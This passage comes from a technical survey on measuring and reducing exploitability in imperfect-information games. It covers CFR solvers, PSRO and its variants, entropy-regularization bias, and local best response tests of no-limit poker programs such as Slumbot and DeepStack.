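Within these limits, the comparison is good evidence that using a population or a game-theoretic algorithm doesn't necessarily make an agent harder to exploit, but much weaker evidence about what the best versions of those methods could achieve.

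### The gap to exact solvers

The five games are small enough for tabular solvers, which store a separate entry for every action at every information set. Rudolph and colleagues ran several of these on the four board games for 512 iterations. CFR+ resets negative regret totals to zero. Discounted CFR shrinks old regrets so that early mistakes matter less, and PCFR+ also anticipates the next round of regrets. They reached the following exploitabilities:

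| Game | Fictitious play | CFR | CFR+ | Discounted CFR | PCFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 0.0000002 | 0.0000004 | 0.0000004 | 0.0000004 | 0.0000005 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.1930 | 0.0296 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 | 0.0006 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.1016 | 0.0108 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 | 0.0019 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.2872 | 0.0162 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |

The formula given for the library leaves out the division by two, so these figures may be NashConv, which is twice the exploitability. Either way, the neural networks are much more exploitable. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, the PPO policy loses 0.03 per game to MMD, so its exploitability is at least 60 times the figure for discounted CFR. In Abrupt Dark Hex, PPG's exploitability is more than 20 times the figure for PCFR+. The true ratios are probably higher, since MMD is unlikely to be a best response to either policy.

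Fictitious play does badly in three of the four games, even though it uses exact best responses here. Its exploitability figures are still between 0.10 and 0.29 after 512 rounds, so better networks alone would not make a deep learning version converge quickly.

The comparison between solvers and networks is uneven, because a solver is given the rules and processes the entire game at every iteration, while the networks were trained on 10 million sampled steps. The main calculation in each solver iteration takes 30 to 90 seconds, so 512 iterations would take roughly 4 to 13 hours. Anyone who simply wanted to play these games well would use a solver. The games are useful as tests because researchers can measure how much error a network can still have after training, which they can't do directly in a game like Stratego.

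### Newer methods on the same games

Later work has improved on these policy gradient results. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, identify a source of noise in PPO's training signal. PPO estimates how much better an action is than the policy's average, and the usual estimator, generalized advantage estimation (GAE), relies partly on what happens later in the sampled game. The resulting noise usually fades when a single agent learns a task, because its policy becomes less random, but it persists in games where the equilibrium itself is random.

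In matching pennies, player 1 secretly picks heads or tails, then player 2 picks, and player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. At equilibrium, player 2 picks each side half the time, so both of player 1's actions are worth exactly 0 and have a true advantage of 0. But player 1 wins or loses 1 in every game, so with GAE at its longest horizon, the estimated advantage of the action is +1 or −1, even if the network's value for every position is exact. These estimates average out to 0, but each one still changes the policy.

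Fan and Farina's algorithm, VRPO, also learns a value for each action in each position. It averages these values over the actions the players might take next, so the estimate doesn't depend on which action they happen to choose. With exact values, the estimate in matching pennies is always 0.

Fan and Farina tested VRPO on Abrupt Dark Hex, Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Liar's Dice, with five seeds for each configuration and about four million games per run. They compared it with four policy gradient methods that had been tuned to beat the results of Rudolph and colleagues. VRPO's exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of any of the four, and it used about 5% more computation. The improvement is small compared with the gap between networks and solvers.

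Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that R-NaD did poorly because of its update rule, which researchers have refined much less than policy gradients, and that its idea of periodically replacing the reference policy is sound. Their method, *NashPG*, keeps the changing reference but updates the policy with a standard policy gradient method such as PPO. An idealized version provably moves closer to equilibrium in every round, though this guarantee does not cover the neural network version. In Leduc, Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, NashPG's exploitability was comparable to or lower than that of earlier methods that learn without a model of the game.

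Some policy gradient methods now have convergence proofs. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2025) proves that one such method can approach a regularized equilibrium through self-play. "Best-iterate" means that some policy during training gets close, though not necessarily the last one. *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (Kalogiannis and Farina, 2025) proves convergence even though the optimization problem is nonconvex, which in general can leave a learner stuck at a poor solution. But as Fan and Farina note, no general convergence theorem covers PPO or VRPO with neural networks, so measuring a particular network is still the only way to know how exploitable it is.

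*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) points out that the games used by Rudolph and colleagues pose little or no exploration challenge, so the benchmark may be too easy in this respect. The games are short, so even random play often reaches a win or a loss that the agent can learn from. In a long game with rare rewards, an agent may never come across the situations that matter.

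The paper introduces longer games whose exploitability is still quick to compute exactly. Its method starts some training games from positions found in existing data. This let policy gradient methods reach low exploitability on a fixed budget in games that are much harder to explore. In games with hidden information, however, starting partway through can bias the equilibrium that the agent learns, because it can change how likely each hidden state is, and the right action depends on those odds. The paper offers a way to reduce this bias.

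### Algorithms written by language models

Language models can also search for new learning algorithms. When Li and colleagues selected game-playing programs by match results, one evolved component made the programs more exploitable. Their other 2026 study, *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, made low exploitability the goal of the search.

The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score best. They began with CFR+ and let the model change how the algorithm accumulates regrets, turns them into a policy and averages its policies. They scored each version by its exact exploitability after a fixed number of iterations in four small games, including Leduc and a version of Liar's Dice. All the algorithms were tabular, with no neural networks.

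The search produced an algorithm called VAD-CFR. The researchers compared it with seven existing versions of CFR on 18 games, 14 of which were not used in the search, and ran each algorithm for 1,000 iterations. VAD-CFR had the lowest exploitability in 15 games and was in the top three in the rest. In three-player Leduc, its exploitability fell below 0.001 while most of the others leveled off higher, although low exploitability does not guarantee safety in a three-player game.

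To find out which parts mattered, Li and colleagues removed them one at a time. They reported the changes on a logarithmic scale, averaged over the middle half of the games. Converted to ratios, the results show how many times higher exploitability became without each part:

| Part removed | Four training games | Fourteen other games |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting to how much regrets fluctuate | 7 | 1.07 |
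| Boosting new regrets | 9 | 1.6 |
| Predicting the next regrets | 11 million | 8 |
| Discounting negative regrets more strongly | 16,000 | 12 |
| Waiting 500 iterations before averaging | 180,000 | 100 |

The first two parts helped far more in the training games than in other games, which suggests that the search had fitted the algorithm to the training games. A simpler algorithm, WOP-CFR, keeps only the other three parts. Its exploitability was about six times that of VAD-CFR in the training games but 24% lower than VAD-CFR's in the other games.

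The most important change, and the simplest, was to wait 500 iterations before averaging policies, which keeps CFR's poor early policies out of the final average. But 500 iterations is exactly half the budget in the evaluation, so the best delay might be different for a longer or shorter run. The change to discounting is modest. By default, Discounted CFR halves negative regret totals at each iteration. With the exponent that the language model chose, the same formula would keep about a third of them at iteration 1,000.

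The researchers also had the model rewrite the rules that PSRO uses to mix its population, both for training new policies and for measuring exploitability. The resulting algorithms were competitive with the best human-designed versions. These tests gave PSRO exact best responses and exact payoffs, so they don't show whether the new rules would help when PSRO has to learn its responses with a neural network, as it did in the comparison by Rudolph and colleagues.

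## Why some exploitability remains after training

The neural networks in the last section ended up far more exploitable than the tabular solvers, and the exploitability figure alone isn't enough to tell why. The population may lack necessary policies, or the best responses used in training may be weak. A regularization penalty may also pull the agent toward the wrong policy, and a network may play badly in situations it has rarely seen. Each of these errors has a different measurable effect and calls for a different remedy.

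### Policies missing from the population

PSRO can play only mixtures of the policies it has found so far. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, split the NashConv of such a mixture into two parts. For player $i$, let $m_i$ be the highest average payoff that any policy already in the population gets against the opponent's mixture, and let $g_i$ be the extra amount that player could win with a policy outside the population. Then

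$$\mathrm{NashConv}(\pi)=\underbrace{m_1+m_2}_{\text{what population members can win}}+\underbrace{g_1+g_2}_{\text{discovery gap}}$$

Rock-paper-scissors shows how the two parts can trade off. Suppose each player's population contains only rock and paper, and both players use the same mixture:

| Mixture | Best member wins | Scissors would add | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All paper | 0 | 1 | 1 |
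| 1/4 rock, 3/4 paper | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 rock, 2/3 paper | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 rock, 1/2 paper | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

With only rock and paper available, the equilibrium of this restricted game is to always play paper. No member can beat it, so a test against existing members alone would give an exploitability of zero, although the true value is 1. The discovery gap can also be misleading. It is zero at 1/3 rock and 2/3 paper, because scissors scores no higher on average than paper against that mixture, but every mixture without scissors is exploitable.

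Population exploitability avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on one particular mixture. It is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the population can achieve:

$$\mathrm{PE}(\Pi)=\min_{\sigma\in\Delta(\Pi)}\mathrm{exploitability}(\sigma)$$

Here $\Delta(\Pi)$ is the set of mixtures of the population $\Pi$. For a population of rock and paper, population exploitability is 1/3. An agent that always plays paper has an exploitability of 1, so 1/3 comes from the missing scissors policy and the other 2/3 from a poor choice of mixture.

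The same thing happens in larger games. Wang and colleagues ran a method called online double oracle on a four-card version of Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards simultaneously for prizes. After 200 best-response checks per player, the average policy had an exploitability of 0.172, while the equilibrium of the restricted game had an exploitability of 0.366. Since the average policy was a mixture of the population, population exploitability was at most 0.172. Using the equilibrium to measure population exploitability would therefore have overstated it by a factor of at least two.

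### Choosing which policy to add

Standard PSRO trains a best response against the population's equilibrium mixture and adds it to the population. The new policy beats that mixture, but it may do little to lower population exploitability. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that, in the worst case, any rule for adding policies that uses only results among existing members either fails to converge or has to add every policy in the game.

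The Global PSRO algorithm compares several possible additions to the population before choosing one. In each round, it takes 16 mixtures of the current population, one from the usual equilibrium and 15 at random, and trains a response to each. It then estimates what population exploitability would be if each response joined. To make each estimate, it runs a regret-minimizing algorithm to search for the safest mixture of the enlarged population while training a network to exploit that mixture. It adds the response with the lowest estimate to the population, along with the policy trained to exploit the corresponding mixture.

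Training 16 separate networks would require a lot of compute, so one network takes the mixture as an input and produces all 16 responses, and another does the same for the estimates. Estimation error alone can easily make a useless candidate appear to lower population exploitability, so the score penalizes candidates that the safest mixture hardly uses.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Kuhn poker, Leduc, a small Liar's Dice and two sizes of Goofspiel. All methods had the same total number of game steps, including those Global PSRO spent on its estimates. In the 13-card Goofspiel, each response trained for 2.4 million steps, and estimated population exploitability fell as follows:

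| Total steps | Global PSRO | Standard PSRO | Anytime PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.2 million | 0.305 | 0.579 | 0.404 |
| 38.4 million | 0.160 | 0.411 | 0.223 |
| 76.8 million | 0.056 | 0.284 | 0.223 |
| 115.2 million | 0.079 | 0.206 | 0.183 |
| 153.6 million | 0.046 | 0.193 | 0.191 |

Anytime PSRO, an earlier method, responds to the population's safest mixture but doesn't compare candidates. The best of the other methods finished at 0.132. On the smaller games, choosing at random among the same candidates was one of the two changes that hurt Global PSRO most, so much of its improvement comes from how it chooses among them. In Kuhn poker, standard PSRO did about as well as Global PSRO or slightly better, because a small population soon covers the whole game.

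The Goofspiel figures are estimates averaged over four runs. A weak attacker makes an estimate too low, while a search that misses the safest mixture makes it too high. The rise from 0.056 to 0.079 partway through is within the variation between runs. Even so, standard PSRO's final figure is about four times Global PSRO's, which suggests that poorly chosen policies accounted for much of standard PSRO's remaining exploitability.

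### Best responses that fall short

PSRO's learned best responses are only approximate. Suppose the learned response $b_i$ scores within $\delta$ of a true best response and gains at most $\varepsilon$ over player $i$'s current policy. The most that player could gain is then

$$\max_s u_i(s,\pi_{-i})-u_i(\pi)=\underbrace{\max_s u_i(s,\pi_{-i})-u_i(b_i,\pi_{-i})}_{\le\,\delta}+\underbrace{u_i(b_i,\pi_{-i})-u_i(\pi)}_{\le\,\varepsilon}\le\varepsilon+\delta$$

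where $\pi_{-i}$ is the opponent's policy. Adding the two players' gains gives a NashConv of at most $2(\varepsilon+\delta)$, and an exploitability of at most $\varepsilon+\delta$.

Researchers can measure $\varepsilon$ by playing the response against the current mixture. They usually can't measure $\delta$, because that would require a better response than the one they have. If new responses gain only 0.01 but could be 0.10 short of optimal, exploitability could be as high as 0.11 even though training appears to have converged. An evaluator can reveal this underestimate by training a stronger attacker and measuring a higher exploitability.

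Wang and colleagues tested the effect by deliberately damaging exact best responses. In one version, they replaced the chosen action with a random one at 10% of information sets on average. In the other, they computed an exact response to just ten policies sampled from the opponent's mixture. The table shows the exploitability of online double oracle after 200 checks per player, with payoffs scaled so that the largest possible win is 1:

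| Game | Exact responses | Random actions at 10% | Ten sampled opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 0.0019 | 0.0039 | 0.0024 |
| Leduc | 0.0142 | 0.0218 | 0.0303 |
| Leduc with eight cards | 0.0139 | 0.0193 | 0.0253 |
| Colonel Blotto | 0.0260 | 0.0255 | 0.0280 |
| Goofspiel with four cards | 0.172 | 0.208 | 0.227 |
| Liar's Dice with five-sided dice | 0.333 | 0.320 | 0.872 |

In five of the six games, responding perfectly to the wrong opponents did more harm than responding imperfectly to the right ones. The difference was tiny in Blotto and very large in Liar's Dice. Each kind of error was tested at only one level, so which one does more harm might change with more sampled opponents or more random actions.

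Imperfect responses can also change which algorithm is best. When a new policy joins the population, online double oracle resets all weights to be equal. Wang and colleagues propose giving the new policy the weight it would have earned had it been there from the start. With exact responses in Leduc, their basic method lowered exploitability from 0.0142 to 0.0097. With the random actions, it did worse than online double oracle, at 0.0307 against 0.0218. A version that relied less on past results did better than both.

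### Sharing games between players

Getting more training out of each game can produce better responses from the same number of games. Standard PSRO trains each player's response in separate games. Bighashdel and colleagues instead record games in which everyone follows the current mixtures, then compute all the players' responses from the same record, a method they call joint experience best response. Their poker experiments ran for 100 iterations and trained each response on 10,000 games, so standard PSRO used 2 million games for its two players and the joint version used 1 million.

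In Kuhn poker, the joint version stayed close to standard PSRO, but in Leduc its NashConv stalled at a higher level because the record covered only situations that the current mixtures produced. A best response may need to reach other situations, and the record has little or no information about what would happen in them.

The researchers tried several remedies. Keeping the old policy wherever there was little recorded data helped, but the results were still much worse than standard PSRO's. They also had players explore while recording. Random exploration worked best at a rate of 0.1, and above 0.4 it was worse than no exploration. Exploring with the responses still in training, at a rate of about 0.5, worked best overall and came close to standard PSRO's NashConv with half the games. Training the responses separately in every tenth iteration closed the remaining gap and brought the total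 to about 1.1 million games.

Exploration has only a weak theoretical guarantee. If players explore at rate $\lambda$ and each response is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal against the exploring opponents, the final policies are an $(\varepsilon+2R\lambda)$-Nash equilibrium, where $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. Payoffs in Leduc run from −13 to 13, so $R$ is 26. At a rate of 0.5, $2R\lambda$ is also 26, which is already the most a player could gain by changing policy. Even a rate of 0.1 allows each player a gain of 5.2, more than the two players together could gain against opponents who act at random. The evidence for the method therefore comes from the experiments, which averaged three runs per setting.

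Bighashdel and colleagues also tried three games with continuous movement, where they could only estimate NashConv, by training attackers. The exploring version again did about as well as standard PSRO. Weak attackers would make both estimates too low, so this result is less convincing than the exact ones in poker.

### When regularization moves the target

Regularization can leave an agent exploitable even if every calculation is exact. Consider a game in which each player has two actions and the table shows the row player's payoffs:

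| | Column's first action | Column's second action |
|---|---|---|
| Row's first action | 2 | −1 |
| Row's second action | −1 | 1 |

Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the row and column players choose their first actions. The row player's first action earns $3q-1$ and the second earns $1-2q$, so the first is better by $5q-2$. For the column player, the first action is better by $2-5p$. At the Nash equilibrium both differences are zero, so $p=q=0.4$, and the value of the game is 0.2.

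Now give each player a bonus for entropy, multiplied by a temperature $\alpha$. The equilibrium conditions that Sokota and colleagues give for this kind of game become

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{5q-2}{\alpha},\qquad \ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{2-5p}{\alpha}$$

At $p=q=0.4$, the right-hand sides are zero but the left-hand sides are about −0.41. The Nash equilibrium is therefore not a solution at any positive temperature. Solving the equations numerically gives the regularized equilibrium:

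| Temperature | $p$ | $q$ | NashConv | Steps to halve the guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.196 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.409 | 0.393 | 0.032 | 280 |
| 0.01 | 0.401 | 0.399 | 0.003 | 28,000 |

At a temperature of 1, the row player's policy guarantees about 0.023 per game, while an equilibrium policy would guarantee 0.2. The column player's policy gives up at most 0.218, close to the ideal of 0.2, so nearly all of the NashConv comes from the row player.

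A very low temperature nearly removes the error but makes guaranteed convergence much slower. Sokota and colleagues' theorem for magnetic mirror descent gives an upper bound on how far the policies can be from the regularized equilibrium. The last column shows how many steps it takes for that bound to halve in this game, using the largest step size the theorem allows. Actual training may be faster, but the trade-off explains why developers don't set the temperature close to zero.

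Magnetic mirror descent with a fixed temperature and magnet keeps this bias, so its measured exploitability levels off. Lowering the temperature and training again reduces that level, but more steps at the same temperature don't.

Removing the penalty would bring back the cycling. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) prove in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* that a standard learning rule without such a penalty keeps returning close to its starting point when the equilibrium gives every action some probability. The penalty for each action depends on $\ln(\pi/\mu)$, where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\mu$ is the reference policy. Their solution, which regularized Nash dynamics uses, keeps the penalty but repeatedly resets $\mu$ to the policy that training has settled on.

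In the example, with the temperature still at 1, the first solution has a NashConv of 0.196. Successive resets reduce it to 0.155, 0.099, 0.083, 0.060 and 0.035 as the policies spiral toward 0.4. Perolat and colleagues prove that each reset reduces the total KL distance from the Nash equilibrium to the players' policies by at least the distance between the new policies and the old reference. Progress can stop only when the new policies are identical to the old reference. Then $\ln(\pi/\mu)$ is zero, so the penalty no longer favors one action over another and the policies are an equilibrium of the original game.

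Magnetic mirror descent can use similar corrections. Sokota and colleagues lowered the temperature during training in one variant and let the magnet trail the current policy in another. In small games, both variants approached the Nash equilibrium and were competitive with CFR, though CFR+ did best.

Removing the bias in theory doesn't guarantee lower exploitability after a limited amount of training. Holeček and Lisý trained both methods on 13-card Goofspiel and on Battleship with a 5×5 board, then trained ten attackers per seat against each finished policy. The sum of the best attackers' winnings is a lower bound on NashConv:

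| Game | Method | After 20,000 batches | After 30,000 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel | Magnetic mirror descent | 0.741 | 0.732 |
| Goofspiel | Regularized Nash dynamics | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Battleship | Magnetic mirror descent | 1.161 | 1.022 |
| Battleship | Regularized Nash dynamics | 1.326 | 1.155 |

Magnetic mirror descent barely improved in Goofspiel over the last 10,000 batches. Regularization may have been limiting it, or the network may have stopped learning for some other reason. Only a run at a lower temperature could distinguish these explanations. In Battleship, magnetic mirror descent was still improving and was ahead of regularized Nash dynamics, so the bias from regularization was probably not the main problem there.

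### Situations that training rarely visits

A network's mistakes in rare situations have almost no effect on its training results. Suppose an agent makes a mistake that loses one point in a position that comes up once in 10,000 training games. The mistake lowers its average score by 0.0001 points, which is too little to notice. But an opponent who can force the position gains one point every game. If forcing it requires a card that comes up one time in ten, the opponent can still gain an average of 0.1 points per game from this mistake alone.

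Much of an agent's exploitability can come from positions that are rare only because ordinary opponents avoid them, since an attacker is free to play into them. An agent with this weakness does well in matches and against its training opponents but loses heavily to an attacker that has learned to reach those positions.

Changing how training samples games helps only partly. Self-play mostly visits positions that the current policies lead to. ESCHER, the CFR-based method in the earlier comparison, instead collects its data with a policy that picks actions uniformly at random, but Rudolph and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to cover the lines of play that matter. If a strong line requires ten particular moves from one player, with five options each time, random play by that player will follow it about once in 10 million games.

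Some approximation errors also last throughout training. In Holeček and Lisý's NashDreamer, a network learns a model of the game, and the agent trains partly on games the model generates. In Leduc poker, the model never properly learned to distinguish different deals of private cards, and the agent ended up more exploitable than one trained without a model. Adjusting the model's training fixed most of the damage, but the model still sometimes dealt both players the same card. An agent that plays such a faulty version of the game perfectly can still be exploitable in the real one.

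## Finding weaknesses in poker agents with local best response

In no-limit hold'em, a bet can be any whole number of chips from a minimum up to everything the player has left. Under the rules of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, each player starts every hand with 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds, so a player can have thousands of actions to choose from in a single situation. This is why the two-player game has about $10^{160}$ decision points. At the speed of the limit hold'em calculation, computing a best response would take around $10^{148}$ processor-days.

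Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response (LBR), an attack that avoids this calculation. LBR plays ordinary hands against a program and looks up the program's probabilities only in the situations that come up. It chooses each action by looking one step ahead, without working out a complete policy in advance.

### How the test works

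LBR has access to the program's policy but can't see its cards. Instead, it keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 two-card hands the program might hold, a list that poker players call a range. At the start, every hand that doesn't use one of LBR's own cards is equally likely. When the program takes action $a$ in public state $s$, LBR updates the probability $r(h)$ of each hand $h$ by Bayes' rule:

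$$r'(h)=\frac{r(h)\,\pi(a\mid s,h)}{\sum_{h'}r(h')\,\pi(a\mid s,h')}$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s,h)$ is the probability that the program takes this action with hand $h$. Because LBR knows the policy, the update is exact.

On its own turn, LBR calculates its chance $w$ of having the better hand at the showdown, averaged over the program's range and every way of dealing the remaining public cards. It assumes that after this turn both players only check or call. If the pot holds $P$ chips and calling costs $c$, the value of calling, compared with folding, is

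$$U(\text{call})=wP-(1-w)c$$

For a raise of $b$ chips, LBR first adds up the probability $f$ that the program folds. It then removes the folding hands from the range and recalculates its chance of winning, $w_b$, against those that remain:

$$U(b)=fP+(1-f)\big[w_b(P+b)-(1-w_b)(c+b)\big]$$

LBR takes the action with the highest value, or folds if none is positive.

Suppose all the public cards are on the table, the pot is 100 chips, and the program is equally likely to have a better or a worse hand than LBR. The program checks with 40% of its better hands and 80% of its worse ones. After a check, LBR's chance of being ahead rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so checking is worth 67 chips on average. If LBR bets 100 chips instead, suppose the program folds a quarter of its remaining worse hands and calls with everything else. The bet then wins 100 chips with probability 1/6, wins 200 with probability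 1/2 and loses 100 with probability 1/3. It is worth 83 chips on average, so LBR bets. If the program folded three quarters of those worse hands, the bet would be worth only 50 chips, and LBR would check.

These values can be badly wrong, since real opponents often bet again. But LBR uses them only to choose its actions, and the test measures what it wins over many hands. LBR follows the rules of poker and never uses the program's hidden cards, so an attacker could use the same policy. Its expected winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, whatever bet sizes the researcher lets it consider. Luck can push the average of a finite sample above the true value, so each result needs a margin of error.

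Against a program that always calls, the tightness of LBR's bound depends on which actions LBR can use. The best strategy against this program is to wait for all the public cards, then go all-in whenever the chance of being ahead is more than half. This wins about 50,000 mbb/g in no-limit hold'em, compared with 1,163 against the same policy in limit hold'em. LBR won 34,000 when it could make pot-sized and all-in bets in every round, and 49,000 when it had to check or call in the first two of the four betting rounds. When it could only fold or call, it won nothing.

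### What LBR won from competition programs

The best programs in the competition at the time all worked roughly the same way. Their developers built a simplified game that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes, then solved it with a version of CFR. During a match, the program played its hand as if it were a typical one from its group and converted any bet size missing from the simplified game into one that was included.

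Baby Tartanian8, Slumbot and Act1 took the top three places in 2016, and less than 24 mbb/g separated the players in each of their matches. Lisý and Bowling tested Slumbot and Act1, along with two earlier entrants from the University of Alberta. They also tested a program that didn't group cards at all. The table shows LBR's winnings in mbb/g, with 95% margins of error between 37 and 163:

| Bets open to LBR | Rounds | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | No card grouping |
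|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fold or call) | All | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Pot-sized, all-in | Last two | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| The program's own sizes | Last two | 4,743 | 4,789 | not tested | not tested | −536 |
| 56 sizes | All | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 sizes | Last two | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

The 56 bet sizes run from a twentieth of the pot to about 95 times the pot, plus all-in. In the table, "last two" means that LBR could only check or call in the first two rounds.

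Each of the four competition programs lost more than 3,180 mbb/g in LBR's best setting, even after subtracting the margin of error. A player who folds every hand loses 750, so against a worst-case opponent these programs would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. Their close match results did not reveal this weakness. The competition's winner, Baby Tartanian8, was not available for the test. Its developers had simplified its final policy to fit a limit on disk space, and Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable too.

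Act1 lost to Slumbot in the competition but lost less to local best response (LBR) than Slumbot did. This doesn't establish that Act1 is less exploitable, because a program's loss to LBR is only a lower bound on its exploitability, and LBR may have missed more in one program than in the other.

### Card grouping and bet sizes

The third row of the table isolates the effect of card grouping. There, LBR uses only the bet sizes in a program's simplified game, so the program never has to translate a bet. Because these programs had nearly solved their simplified games, Lisý and Bowling attribute the remaining loss to card grouping. Hyperborean 2014 lost 4,789 mbb/g, and unfamiliar bet sizes didn't increase its loss. Unfamiliar bet sizes did increase Hyperborean 2013's loss, from 4,743 to 5,062 mbb/g, but about 94% of the larger loss occurred without them.

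But LBR can win heavily through bet sizes alone. The program without card grouping knew only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and go all-in. Even with so few actions and stacks of only 100 big blinds, its policy took almost 2 terabytes to store and about 14 processor-years to compute. LBR won 2,403 mbb/g against it when allowed all 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, and 1,849 with just five (the minimum; two, four and eight times the pot; and all-in).

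Translating bets loses so many chips because a program may call large bets too often. A bluff of $b$ chips into a pot of $P$ wins $P$ if the opponent folds and loses $b$ if the opponent calls with a better hand, so it breaks even when the opponent folds $b/(P+b)$ of the time. That fraction is 1/2 for a pot-sized bet and 8/9 for a bet of eight times the pot. A program that treats the larger bet as pot-sized may call half the time instead of one time in nine. An opponent who bets eight times the pot with a certain winner then collects an average of four pots from these calls instead of 8/9 of a pot.

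Choosing randomly between the nearest known bet sizes, instead of always using the closest one, reduced the loss only to 1,981 ± 224 mbb/g. The two weaknesses therefore can't be treated as shares of a fixed total. Removing card grouping eliminates one of them, but it uses so much memory that the program can include very few bet sizes.

### How the test fails

The program without card grouping also showed the limits of LBR. The researchers could compute a true best response limited to the program's own four actions, and it won 90 mbb/g. With the same actions, LBR lost 536 mbb/g, which was 626 mbb/g worse than the best response, and so failed to detect that the program could be exploited.

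Giving LBR more options can lower its winnings. This can't happen with a true best response, which need not use an extra option. Against Hyperborean 2014, LBR won 4,675 mbb/g with 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, but only 574 mbb/g when it could use them in every round. Within the last two rounds, replacing the pot-sized and all-in bets with all 56 sizes lowered its winnings against Slumbot from 4,020 to 3,763 mbb/g.

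Local best response (LBR) can miss winnings because it greedily makes whichever bet looks best, assuming that no more betting will follow. A large early bet may drive the opponent out before the pot has grown, or commit LBR's chips before later cards and actions reveal more about the opponent's hand. LBR also never plans a bluff over two rounds or checks a strong hand to win more later. Evaluators therefore have to try several restrictions on its betting and keep the best result, and they still don't know how much a better attacker would win.

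### Programs that search during play

*DeepStack* (2017) describes a program, built at the University of Alberta with Czech collaborators, that avoids both weaknesses LBR had exposed. At each decision, DeepStack solves the next part of the game for every hand it could hold, and a neural network estimates the value of what comes after. DeepStack starts from the opponent's actual bet, so it doesn't need to translate the bet. It groups cards only when estimating later values, not when identifying its own hand.

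Its developers ran LBR in four settings, with these results in mbb/g:

| Options open to LBR | Against Slumbot 2016 | Against DeepStack |
|---|---|---|
| Fold or call in every round | 522 ± 50 | −428 ± 87 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets in the last two rounds | 4,020 ± 115 | −383 ± 219 |
| 56 sizes in the last two rounds | 3,763 ± 104 | −775 ± 255 |
| 56 sizes in the second round only | 1,227 ± 79 | −602 ± 214 |

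The last setting targets the second round, where DeepStack depends most on its neural networks, and LBR lost there too. This is good evidence that DeepStack doesn't make the crude errors that LBR easily found in the competition programs. The developers acknowledged that the result didn't prove DeepStack flawless and suggested that finding its flaws would take a more sophisticated search. DeepStack's method has a theoretical limit on exploitability, but that limit isn't guaranteed to hold in actual play, because the program considers only a few bet sizes to run faster.

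ReBeL, a later program that also combines search with neural networks, won 881 mbb/g from LBR in the setting with pot-sized and all-in bets, compared with 383 mbb/g for DeepStack. This difference doesn't show that ReBeL is less exploitable, because LBR lost to both programs and so gives no lower bound above zero on the exploitability of either.

The size of the loss mostly reflects LBR's own mistakes. In this setting, LBR has to call every bet in the first two rounds, however weak its hand, which a real attacker wouldn't do. It lost more to ReBeL than the 750 mbb/g it would have lost by folding every hand. In the same setting, it also lost 536 mbb/g to the program without card grouping, even though an attacker using other bet sizes could win more than 2,400 mbb/g from that program. ReBeL adds unfamiliar bets to its search, so it may well not have the same weakness, but this setting couldn't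 have revealed the weakness if it did.

### OpenHoldem's learned best responses

A stronger test would let the attacker learn from experience. In *OpenHoldem*, a set of no-limit programs and evaluation methods, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) proposed such attackers, which they called deep reinforcement learning based best responses. However, they published only LBR exploitability results for their own programs, so the paper provides no evidence on whether a learned attacker would find weaknesses that LBR misses.

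LBR lost to both OpenHoldem programs with reported LBR results. It lost between 27 and 708 mbb/g to a reimplementation of DeepStack, depending on the allowed actions, and about 336 mbb/g over 40,000 hands to an agent trained by self-play. Li and colleagues acknowledged that this didn't prove the self-play agent flawless, but still concluded that its exploitability was low. That conclusion is too strong, because LBR lost by more to the program without card grouping when LBR's bet sizes were restricted.

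### Measurements from 2026

Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, used LBR to test a new kind of no-limit agent. Its network draws bet sizes from a continuous range instead of a fixed list, so training exposes it to many different bets. They trained it by self-play for four days with a form of magnetic mirror descent, and it plays without search. LBR lost 1,623 ± 159 mbb/g to the final version, more than twice what it would lose by folding every hand.

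In 900,000 hands against the current version of Slumbot, the agent won 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/g, which is statistically a tie. LBR had won about 4,000 mbb/g from the 2016 version of Slumbot. If the current version still has similar weaknesses, this is another case of two evenly matched programs where one is far more exploitable by a simple attack. The new agent's full exploitability is still unknown. Learned attackers can also fail. In Sequential Blotto, a smaller game, Kubíček and colleagues trained attackers that lost to some of the agents they were supposed to exploit.

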